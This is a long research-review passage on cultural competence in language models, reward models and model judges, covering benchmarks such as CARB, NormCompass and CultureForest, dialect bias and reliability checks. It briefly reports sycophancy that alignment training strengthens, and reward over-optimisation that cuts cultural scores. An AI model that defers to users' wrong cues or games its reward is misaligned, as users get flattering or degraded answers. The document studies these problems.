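A model can mention Japan often without understanding it well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did badly on the Japanese scenes in the CEDAR emotion test. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared models' advice to users in different countries with the values that people there report in surveys. The advice to Japanese users was more traditional and group-oriented than the survey answers. The paper attributes this to stereotypes in English-language media but does not test that explanation. If the explanation is right, a model can have plenty of text about a country and still misjudge its people, because too much of the text comes from outsiders or is out of date.

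### Other changes after pretraining

Later training data also contains less cultural material. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of a web corpus used for pretraining, compared with 12% of Dolci, 18% of a preference dataset and under 1% of a dataset for training models to reason. For conversation, the share fell from 61% in the web corpus to 6% in Dolci.

The real decline is probably smaller than the measured one. The researchers labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in later training data, and a long page has more chances to mention a festival or a dish. They also took 10,000 documents from most languages, whereas real pretraining data contain far more English. Human labellers often disagreed about what counted as cultural. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't necessarily forget a custom just because the later data don't mention it.

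Their training experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned two copies of a small base model on the same examples, but labelled one copy's examples with features such as the kind of culture, the location and the language. The copy trained with labels scored 8 points higher on NormAd, which tests etiquette, and 1 point lower on BLEnD, which tests everyday cultural facts. The labels told the model little about any country's customs, so the gain on etiquette suggests that they helped it use knowledge it already had, which fits non-use. The lack of any gain on facts also fits non-use.

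Some errors appear in later training, even when the examples have little to do with culture. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in Japanese, largely on mathematics and code. It got worse at judging everyday moral situations, both those from Japan and English ones translated into Japanese. The researchers concluded that it had lost some general social judgement rather than knowledge specific to Japan.

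Excessive agreement also seems to come mostly from later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether a cue, such as the user suggesting a wrong answer, changed a model's answer. Base models almost never followed the cues. They had internal traces of the tendency, which alignment training made three to five times stronger. A judge with this tendency might excuse a counsellor who agrees too readily with a client.

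Other biases depend mainly on the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of different base models and measured their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning like those psychologists have described in people. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. A similar experiment on judgements of manners could show whether a misreading of taarof comes from the base model or the fine-tuning data.

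Pretraining and later training are also becoming harder to separate. Qwen's developers used finished Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. An error in a Qwen2.5 base model could therefore come from the later training of a Qwen2 model.

### What reward models inherit

Reward models are built on language models, so they could take on a base model's preferences as well as its knowledge. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten of the leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

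The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word on a list as an answer. They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two basic concerns: agency, which is about achieving one's own goals (with words such as "success" and "skills"), and communion, which is about relationships (with words such as "love" and "friends").

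Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values. The differences were modest, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and two bell curves separated by 0.4 overlap by about 84%. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

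The reward models also differed on words for moral concerns. On questions about the greatest thing, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the result for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the other differences are weaker evidence about values.

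Developers train reward models on different data, which could have caused these differences. The researchers therefore tested two language models that the reward models were built on, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They measured the probability each model assigned to each word as an answer and found the same preference for agency in Llama and communion in Gemma. It appeared in the instruction-tuned models and in the pretrained versions, which had no further training.

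They then trained their own reward models from these two starting points, using identical settings and preference data for each pair. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In other runs, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. It made little difference which of two collections the data came from.

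Even that amount didn't always close the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, which leans even more towards communion than Gemma does, still had a gap after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from other developers still had a striking gap after more than 630,000. Those developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

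These runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the reward models could have inherited preferences from that stage as well as from pretraining. The researchers also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and full training might overwrite more of these preferences. All the main tests used single English words, but a judge of conversation has to assess whole replies.

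The study's largest limit is that it doesn't show that a missing culture caused any particular error. It shows only that the choice of base model affects the rewards. "Love" and "freedom" are extremely common words, so Llama's preference between them can't come from never having seen one of them. The two base models also differ in design and much of their training, so the study doesn't show which texts, if any, produced the preference.

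The work by Christian and colleagues is also only indirectly relevant to LLM-GELI. Any preference from o3-mini's pretraining would have to reach the small reward model through the labels it learns from, and they did not test this route.

### How a base model's preference survives training

A policy model has a base model's preferences of its own, and reward training pulls against them. In the training loop described earlier, a penalty λ keeps the policy model close to its starting point. Christian and colleagues use a standard result for what this training would produce if it worked perfectly:

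P_trained(y) = P_base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here P_base(y) is the probability the starting model gives to an answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer. The constant β is 1/λ, so a weaker penalty makes β larger and the reward's effect stronger. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take the silence at lunch after A mentions her father's death. Suppose a model has to say what it meant, and the base model gives "displeasure" a probability of 0.8 and "respect" 0.2. After training, the ratio between them is:

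P(displeasure) / P(respect) = 4 × e^(−β × advantage)

The advantage is how much more reward "respect" gets than "displeasure". The two answers are equally likely when e^(β × advantage) equals 4, so "respect" becomes the more likely answer only if its advantage is greater than ln(4)/β, which is about 1.39 when β is 1.

| Reward advantage of "respect" (β = 1) | P(displeasure) | P(respect) |
|---|---|---|
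| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With an advantage of 1, the reward model prefers the right answer, but the trained model still usually gives the wrong one. Doubling β would halve the threshold to 0.69, but it would also let the trained model move further towards the reward model's other errors.

The formula also shows why it is harder to train a model toward a reading it almost never produces than to correct a preference for another reading. If the base model gave "respect" a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the required advantage would be ln(999), or about 6.9. In practice the problem is worse, because the training loop scores only answers that the model generates, so a correct reading that it almost never generates is almost never rewarded.

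The threshold holds only if the reward model favours the right answer. A reward model built on a similar base model may make the same mistake. If it gave "displeasure" 0.5 more reward, the probability of that answer would rise from 0.80 to 0.87. The penalty would then keep the policy model near a mistaken starting point while the reward pushed it further towards the wrong answer.

### Which explanation fits which error

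The taarof results are best explained, at least for the larger models, by knowledge that the models had but didn't use. These models did much better when the scenes were in Persian, and translating a scene adds no information about Iranian manners. Llama 3 improved less in Persian, so it is more plausible that it lacked the knowledge. It later improved after training on a few hundred examples, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because such examples can teach a new rule as well as bring out one the model had already learned.

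GPT-4's results on the Ethiopian emotion questions suggest another kind of gap, because its main difficulty was probably with Amharic itself. A shortage of Amharic text in the pretraining data could well be the cause, but that would be a shortage of Amharic in general, not necessarily of descriptions of how Ethiopians feel.

The results on the Indian emotion questions come closest to what we would expect if the relevant material were missing from the pretraining data, since every model did badly in both languages and naming India did not help GPT-4. Yet India is one of the best-represented countries in the collections that Sahu and colleagues examined. Perhaps the web has a lot about Indian festivals but little about how people feel when a guest leaves early. The test's short list of emotions could also have caused some of the errors.

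Later training clearly caused some errors. It made Chen and colleagues' counselling models worse at keeping track of a client's goal. Dorna2, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on Persian material, judges Iranian customs less accurately than the original model.

Outsiders can vary o3-mini's prompt, but they can't search its pretraining data or test its base model. If it misreads a silence but interprets it correctly when the prompt includes where the speakers come from, it probably learned the relevant convention but didn't apply it. If it still misreads the silence, the error could come from gaps in the pretraining data or from later training, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which.

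## What happens when reward models score unfamiliar cultures?

Researchers can measure a reward model's errors without knowing what caused them. They give the model several answers to one question, including only one that fits the culture, and check whether it scores that answer highest. These tests are more directly relevant to training than tests of what chatbots write.

### One right answer out of four

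*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test that covers ten cultures. It identifies each culture by its language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai or Vietnamese. Each of the 8,576 items has a question and four answers, one of them right, so random guessing would score 25%.

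The questions cover customs and everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language (mainly idioms). Many of the customs come from the Cultural Atlas, and the values questions come from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about people's beliefs.

The researchers generated the right answers by giving strong language models each question and a reference text about the culture. For the wrong answers, they gave a mixed group of 24 models a text about a different culture, so a wrong answer about Thailand may be a fluent account of a Japanese custom. Three annotators checked 200 items per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time that the right answers were appropriate and the wrong ones inaccurate.

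In this design, the right answers all came from strong models, while some of the wrong ones came from weaker models, so a reward model that favoured good writing could probably beat 25% without knowing anything about Thailand.

The table shows the percentage of items on which four of the ten best models picked the right answer.

| Model | German | Chinese | Thai | English | Arabic | Average of all ten |
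|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (prompted judge) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted judge) | 85.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 78.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 75.3 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

The best model chose an answer written for the wrong culture on nearly a quarter of the items. Seven of the top ten were general language models prompted to judge, and the other three were reward models trained to output a number.

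Values were the hardest area, and scores on them varied a lot between cultures. All the models did well on safety, which makes sense because insults are unwelcome almost everywhere. But no custom settles a survey question such as how much respect children owe their parents. The right answer presumably depends on what most people in the country told the survey, and many others there will have answered differently.

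Zhang and colleagues report that scores were higher, and differed less between models, in languages with more data. But English came only eighth, behind Thai and Vietnamese, when scores were averaged over the ten best models. German came first at 80.5% and Arabic last at 67.5%. The questions differ between languages, so the English ones may be harder. The researchers found that the right and wrong answers for English idioms differed only subtly.

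CARB also provides little evidence about the least-covered cultures, because all ten of its languages have much more text online than Amharic or Somali.

### Scores that follow the label

A reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as that the answer mentions China. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions about customs from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets, and altered the answers in four ways. An invented answer about funerals shows the idea:

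| Alteration | Answer (invented) | Should the score change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | In Chinese culture, guests at a funeral give money in a white envelope. | – |
| Cultural content | In Chinese culture, guests at a funeral give money in a red envelope. | Yes, because red is for weddings and New Year |
| Label removed | Guests at a funeral give money in a white envelope. | No |
| Language | The original answer in German | No |
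| Wording | At a funeral in Chinese culture, money from guests goes in a white envelope. | No |

The researchers tried this on five reward models and five prompted judges. Changing the cultural content affected the score most for the best reward model and the two best judges. For the other seven, changes to labels, language or wording tended to affect it more than changes to the custom did.

Suppose an answer loses 0.2 points for the red envelope and 0.5 for leaving out "In Chinese culture". A wrong answer that includes the phrase would then score higher than a right one that omits it. A policy model trained on these scores would learn to name the culture more often, which is easier than learning its customs.

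Treating language as a surface feature is debatable. Someone who asks a question in Chinese has good reason to want the answer in Chinese, so a lower score for a German reply isn't clearly a mistake. The measure for the prompted judges is also indirect, because the researchers calculated how likely each judge would be to write the answer rather than asking it for a verdict. A sudden switch into German lowers that likelihood regardless of what the judge knows about funerals. The results for labels and wording are easier to interpret.

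### The same answer in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues' other robustness test looked at language alone. They took 100 questions from each language, translated each answer into all ten languages, and had the reward models score every version against the original question. They then compared each translated version's score with that of the version in the question's own language:

consistency = e^(−k × |difference between the two scores|)

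Consistency is 1 if the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. The constant k sets how fast it falls. If k is 1, a gap of half a point gives a consistency of 0.61, and a gap of two points gives 0.14.

The reward models that did better on CARB were generally more consistent, but none was consistent for every language. The best one was fairly stable when the question was in Chinese, while the next two leaned towards English.

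A reward model's penalty for a language cancels out when every candidate reply is in that language. But if a user asks in Korean about a custom and the chatbot sometimes answers in English, training on the scores would make English replies more common, even when the Korean ones describe the custom just as well.

Zhang and colleagues link the problem to an imbalance between languages. If they mean the mix of languages in pretraining, the link is only a hypothesis, because neither test varied the training data. The reward models also learned from human comparisons, which may have been mostly in English. Christian and colleagues' work on inherited values makes it plausible that the base model influenced the reward models, but doesn't show that it caused this inconsistency.

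### A dialect that lowers the score

Reward models can also score varieties of English inconsistently. Web filters have removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language from some pretraining corpora. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 reward models score this variety.

One study used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a general English test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. Software rewrote the questions and answers in African American Language, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the variety had checked. The rewriting was meant to keep the meaning, so the better answer should have stayed better.

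All 17 reward models became less accurate. Average accuracy dropped by 4 points, from about 78% to 74%, and the largest drops were 7 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

Some of the new mistakes were serious. When the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied the number.

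Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same answer in mainstream English and African American Language. On the rewritten texts, all 17 models favoured mainstream English, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, many of them tweets with a mainstream translation, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear preference.

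The strong preference may therefore partly be a reaction to odd-looking text. In earlier tests, students who spoke the variety rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3.01 out of 5. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect check, because they came without questions, and reward models normally score a response to a prompt.

Even when the question was in African American Language, all 17 models gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English. Training on these scores would steer a chatbot away from the user's way of writing. It is less clear whether users would mind, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

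Mire and colleagues found that the datasets used to train reward models contain little African American Language, and they suggest that this partly explains the lower accuracy. That would be a gap in later training data, not in pretraining data.

### Why a translated test is not enough

Developers can check a reward model in other languages with M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) summarises M-RewardBench's main finding as a substantial drop in performance outside English. But the benchmark's questions were written for the English test, so a reward model that understands Japanese can do well on the Japanese version without knowing how Japanese people behave.

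Zhang and colleagues ran M-RewardBench and CARB in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. M-RewardBench has two answers to choose from and CARB has four, so the last two columns correct for guessing, where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score.

| Model | M-RewardBench | CARB | M-RewardBench, corrected | CARB, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.3 | 76.0 | 85 | 68 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.4 | 70.7 | 81 | 61 |
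| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 72.3 | 61 | 63 |
| RRM-7B | 79.9 | 40.9 | 60 | 21 |

GPT-4o and RRM-7B, a small reward model that reasons before it decides, score almost the same on M-RewardBench, a translated test. On CARB, GPT-4o scores 31 points higher. A developer who looked only at M-RewardBench would have no reason to prefer GPT-4o for judging customs.

The choice of reward model also affects the chatbot trained with it. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy model separately with each of 17 reward models, then gave the trained models three tests of cultural knowledge. Reward models with higher CARB scores tended to produce chatbots that did better on these tests, and a linear fit to the CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results (r² above 0.6). For M-RewardBench, r² was below 0.1, which is too low to distinguish from chance with 17 models.

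This is some of the best evidence that a reward model's cultural errors reach the policy model. A general test did not predict these errors, which suggests that they are partly separate from general quality. But the three tests mostly measure knowledge, such as what people eat on a holiday, and a chatbot with that knowledge could still misread a refusal. GPT-4o also helped to write CARB's questions and marked two of the three tests, so its preferences may explain part of the link.

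### Picking the best of sixteen answers

CARB's questions are openly about customs. In everyday situations, people have to notice that a custom applies, and Yuan and colleagues built NormCompass to test this skill. Each of its 222 scenes names a culture and gives clues to a custom without stating it, followed by a question about what a character should do. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, is given the custom and scores each answer from 1 to 5.

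The researchers tested seven general reward models in best-of-N selection. Six language models each wrote 16 answers to every question, and the reward model picked one. The researchers also used the hard, open-ended version of *CultureForest*, limited to 1,870 questions from the cultures their project covered.

| Who picked the answer | NormCompass, 8 answers | NormCompass, 16 answers | CultureForest, 8 answers | CultureForest, 16 answers |
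|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 3.71 | 3.75 | 55.42 | 54.45 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (4B) | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) | 3.79 | 3.80 | 56.68 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (70B) | 3.82 | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |
| CRISP-RM (4B) | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |

On *CultureForest*, all seven general reward models did worse than random choice. They did even worse when choosing from 16 answers than from eight, a pattern consistent with over-optimisation. On NormCompass, the smallest general model matched random choice and the other six did slightly better.

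To judge how bad the *CultureForest* result is, it helps to know how the score works. A small model trained as a verifier estimates whether an answer satisfies, ignores or violates each of three customs. For each custom, the score is in effect:

score = 100 × P(satisfies) − 50 × P(ignores) − 100 × P(violates)

Customs that people may sometimes break count half as much as strict ones. An answer that mentions none of the customs scores −50, even though it breaks none. The leading models seldom violate customs in this test. If violations are close to zero, a score of 56.93 means that answers satisfy about 71% of the customs, and the lowest score in the table, 54.45, means about 70%.

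The general reward models did slightly worse than no selection, which is a poor result for the compute needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model. The verifier matches human labels on only about 81% to 86% of answers from models it wasn't trained on, and a small consistent error in its labels could account for some of the difference.

General reward models' success at choosing culturally better answers also varied with the model that wrote the answers, which the average doesn't show. When choosing among eight answers from Qwen3-8B, all seven general reward models beat random choice, scoring 59.8 to 61.1 against 59.6. They did worse on answers from some other models, including Qwen2.5-7B.

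### A farewell gift in Germany

Polite Guard's scores on the taarof replies did not show whether a reward model would prefer a polite but wrong answer to a polite and right one. Yuan and colleagues tested this by comparing three answers to the same scene. The appropriate answer follows the custom, the generic answer is pleasant but leaves out the action that matters, and the opposite answer does the wrong thing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the answers to be equally fluent and polite, and similar in length.

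In one scene, colleagues in a German office give someone a farewell present. The custom is to open a present when you receive it, so the appropriate answer is to open it in front of the group. The general reward models in this example gave a higher score to the opposite answer, which is to thank everybody warmly and open it later in private.

The wrong answer is attractive because it contains warm thanks and a considerate reason for waiting to open the present. Nobody in the scene would call it rude, but the colleagues may be a little disappointed not to see her reaction. In China, where people often open presents later, the same answer could well be correct.

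The reward models may have responded to the warm and tactful wording instead of applying another country's custom. American manners do not obviously explain the mistake, because the group in an American office would probably also expect to see the present opened.

The other scenes suggest that this was not an isolated case. General reward models could do well at scoring the appropriate answer above the generic one, but were considerably less reliable at scoring it above the opposite one, even though the opposite answer is worse. The appropriate and opposite answers both commit to a definite action, and reward models may score that highly whether or not the action is right.

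The scenes were partly chosen to be clear-cut. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three answers for each of 100 scenes, and the researchers kept the 71 where its own scores put the answers in the intended order. This makes the general models' mistakes more troubling, because they failed on scenes that another model ranked correctly. The selection also favours CRISP-RM, the researchers' own reward model, because it was trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements.

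### Training with a general reward

Yuan and colleagues trained three policy models on a general reward model's scores to see how much damage it might do. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. The reward model was the 4-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. CulShield is a yes-or-no test of cultural knowledge. CuSiR is another reward, which combines a judge's scores for cultural fit, social fit and politeness. CRISP-RM and norm grounding are the researchers' own methods.

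| Qwen3-4B | NormCompass | CultureForest | CultureForest, valid answers only | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.27 | 56.18 | 56.72 | 73.07 |
| Trained with Skywork | 3.52 | 23.96 | 24.29 | 76.66 |
| Trained with CuSiR | 3.08 | 24.52 | 25.30 | 69.53 |
| Trained with CRISP-RM | 3.69 | 57.60 | 58.13 | 80.19 |
| Trained with CRISP-RM and norm grounding | 3.86 | 60.28 | 61.46 | 77.91 |

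Training with Skywork's reward cut the model's *CultureForest* score by more than half, and the score kept falling as training went on. But the same model improved on NormCompass and CulShield.

Formatting errors explain almost none of the fall in Qwen3-4B's score. The models had to answer in a fixed format, and answers that broke it scored zero, so training could have lowered the score by causing more formatting errors without changing the model's advice. But when the researchers excluded invalid answers, the score still fell by 32.4 points, compared with 32.2 when they were included.

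Training with Skywork's reward lowered the *CultureForest* score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another of the policy models, by 8.0 points across all answers and by 13.9 among valid ones. Roughly 15% of this model's answers had been invalid before training, and the training fixed many of them, which hid part of the decline. Qwen3-8B's score fell by 30.7 points across all answers and by 28.8 among valid ones.

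The decline is therefore real, but "cultural damage" overstates it, because a model can lose 32 points on this scale without breaking any custom. If violations stayed near zero, Qwen3-4B went from satisfying about 71% of the customs to about 49%, and did not mention the rest. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many customs the trained model ignored and how many it broke.

Training may have made the chatbot's answers narrower, which would explain all three results. Each scene in NormCompass depends on one custom, while each *CultureForest* question involves three. A chatbot that learned to recommend one definite action and stop there could score higher on NormCompass and much lower on *CultureForest*. Its improvement on CulShield also suggests that it had not lost its knowledge of cultural facts. This explanation is a guess, but the researchers could check it fairly easily by comparing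 answer lengths before and after training.

The CuSiR result weakens the explanation that Qwen3-4B's score fell under the general reward because that reward lacked knowledge of customs. CuSiR's judge of cultural fit was given the relevant custom, but the score still fell to about the same level. Something else about the two rewards may have caused both declines. The training set-up alone can't be responsible, because the model did not decline when CRISP-RM supplied the reward.

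### Training with a cultural reward

CRISP-RM is a reward model trained to judge whether behaviour suits a culture. Yuan and colleagues collected 1,636 customs from three existing tests, including NormAd, and had language models write scenes in which each custom matters. The data cover 19 cultures, including those of Argentina and Vietnam. Several language models then answered questions based on the scenes, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 1 to 5.

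The researchers used these scores to pair better and worse answers to the same question, then trained the reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. They made two versions, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both beat all seven general reward models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, in best-of-N selection on both tests, so the right training examples evidently matter more than size for judging customs.

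They also tried an extra reward for norm grounding. A separate model sees the custom, the chatbot's answer and its stated reason, and estimates whether the reason rests on the custom. The policy model's total reward is:

total reward = CRISP-RM's score + λ × P(the answer is grounded in the custom)

The constant λ sets how much the extra reward counts. The extra reward addresses a problem that came up with taarof, where a reply could follow the custom for a sexist reason.

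The table shows how much each policy model gained, counting only valid answers.

| Policy model | NormCompass, CRISP-RM | NormCompass, with norm grounding | CultureForest, CRISP-RM | CultureForest, with norm grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.37 | +0.50 | +1.4 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.22 | +0.39 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.42 | +0.52 | +9.2 | +10.2 |

The gains on NormCompass call for some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol both provided the training labels for CRISP-RM and graded NormCompass. If its scores favored confident answers or reflected a misunderstanding of a Thai custom, CRISP-RM would learn the same fault and pass it on to the policy model, whose answers GPT-5.6 Sol would then score highly.

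The researchers had two human annotators score 100 answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.73 against 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the annotators, like GPT-5.6 Sol, were told the custom, so their agreement shows that the model can apply a written rule. It doesn't show that the rule is right or that Thais would like the answer.

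*CultureForest* is a better check because a different model does the grading. The gains there are large for the weakest policy model, moderate for Qwen3-4B with norm grounding, and close to zero for Qwen3-8B. The check is not fully independent, because *CultureForest* and NormAd both take customs from the Cultural Atlas. CRISP-RM may therefore have been trained on some of the customs that *CultureForest* tests, although the scenes are different.

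Yuan and colleagues grouped the NormCompass scenes by how well each policy model had recognised the custom before training. Training with CRISP-RM raised the average mark from 2.29 to 3.17 in scenes where the model had missed the custom, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.44 where the model had recognised the custom clearly. With norm grounding, the drop in the second group was smaller, to 4.63.

Chance would produce some of this pattern, because the researchers sampled one answer per scene and used that answer to form the groups. The worst group therefore contains some unlucky answers and the best group some lucky ones. A second sample from the untrained model would probably have moved both groups towards the middle even without training. Scoring such a sample would show how much of the gain and the loss came from training.

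## How can the errors be detected and repaired?

A developer who plans to use a model judge in a new setting, such as family conversations in Amharic, will rarely find a published test that covers it. CARB's ten cultures leave out most of the world, and most tests of manners use short written scenes instead of conversations. The developer therefore has to run their own check, which can be fairly small.

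### A check for a new setting

The first step is to collect conversations from the setting and have people who know that setting rate them. Raters for a culture should differ in age and background, and raters for a domain should be practitioners, such as working therapists. If the developer can still reach the speakers, it is worth asking them how they felt.

The raters work separately, and their agreement with one another is a rough upper limit on how well the judge can be expected to agree with them. The developer should compare the judge with one rater at a time, because comparing it with the majority view would make the judge look better than it is. The developer then rewords the prompt without changing its meaning and repeats the comparison.

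In an invented example, a developer collects 200 turns in which Ethiopian hosts speak to guests. Three local raters and the judge mark every turn as fitting or not, and each marks about 60% as fitting. By chance alone, two raters would agree on about 52% of the turns (0.6² + 0.4²).

| Who is compared (invented) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Local raters with one another | 85% | 0.69 |
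| Judge and raters, first wording | 78% | 0.54 |
| Judge and raters, second wording | 76% | 0.50 |
| Judge and raters, third wording | 67% | 0.31 |

With 200 turns, a figure of 78% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The difference between the first two wordings therefore means little, but the result for the third is a concern, because a developer who had tried only the first would have overestimated the judge's reliability.

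The overall figure can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 24 of the turns are second offers of food, which the raters mostly call fitting, and the judge marks 20 of them as pushy. Those 20 errors would explain nearly all the gap between the judge and the raters under the first wording. A chatbot trained on these verdicts would learn not to offer food twice, even though a kappa of 0.54 might look tolerable. The sample should therefore include many moments where local manners differ from those elsewhere, including some where speakers follow the local manners and some where they violate them.

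Such moments also show when a model treats every culture alike. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries' values clustered near the middle of the scale, far from the survey data. Such a model could do reasonably well on any country whose values are near the middle without being able to tell countries apart.

Running the same check on a familiar culture also helps. If the judge's ratings of American hosts match those of American raters just as poorly, the problem is probably in the task or the prompt, and more knowledge of Ethiopia would not fix it.

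### Why confidence is a poor guide

Having people review only the judgements in which the model has low confidence would take less work than having them review every judgement. This works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and a model that has learnt the wrong custom may still be confident in its errors.

A wide gap between two reward scores has a similar weakness, because it predicts the choices of the raters whose comparisons trained the reward model. If most of those raters were American, the gap could predict Americans' choices accurately but still be badly wrong about what people in Addis Ababa would choose.

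Consistent answers to a repeated prompt are not much better evidence. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with settings that removed randomness, and it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. When they reworded the prompt, its answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable varied, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. A consistency check that repeats one prompt, like the one for LLM-GELI, can't detect this sensitivity to wording.

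These are reasons for caution, but they don't show how often confident judges misread conversations. Testing judges on the locally rated turns can measure this. If a judge reports 90% confidence in its judgements of 50 of those turns, about 45 should be correct.

### Are the tests themselves too unstable?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results of testing a model's cultural leanings may depend more on the test's design than on the model.

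In one study, five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between the human answers from 15 countries was 0.114.

They also tested a more practical judgement. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. The researchers varied four things:

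- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each separately
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach
- whether it had to give its reasons before the rating

Asking for reasons greatly changed the ratings of letters that stressed long-term or short-term goals, but hardly changed the ratings of letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. Some of these variations in the prompt are substantive, however, since a career coach and a hiring manager may reasonably look for different things in a letter, and a judge that reasons before rating is using a different method.

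In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues examined a claim by other researchers that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. Those researchers had forced the model to choose between two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, but the unequal preferences returned when they removed it.

They conclude that the format largely created the preferences, but the neutral option may instead have hidden a real leaning. A reward model has no neutral option. It scores every reply, so even a slight leaning can decide which of two otherwise equal replies training makes more probable.

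The objection does not rule out testing. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid, and Nguyen and Ahmad's later results give some support to that view. They put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models, in 30 wordings with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one wording with ten random seeds, which vary the chance element in a model's output. For each model and question, they calculated:

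noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that they could measure. A change of tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, about as far on a map of cultural values as the distance between some real countries. Yet all ten models that they could place on the map fell in the half that stresses self-expression, which fits earlier findings of a Western tilt. The broad tendency held up even though the exact positions did not. (The other two models refused to answer some of the questions, and a developer's check should count refusals too.)

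The ratio may also make the tests look worse than they are. It divides by the spread between models, not between human populations, so if all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer was clearly unlike what most Egyptians say. It also describes a single answer, and averaging over several wordings would remove some of the noise.

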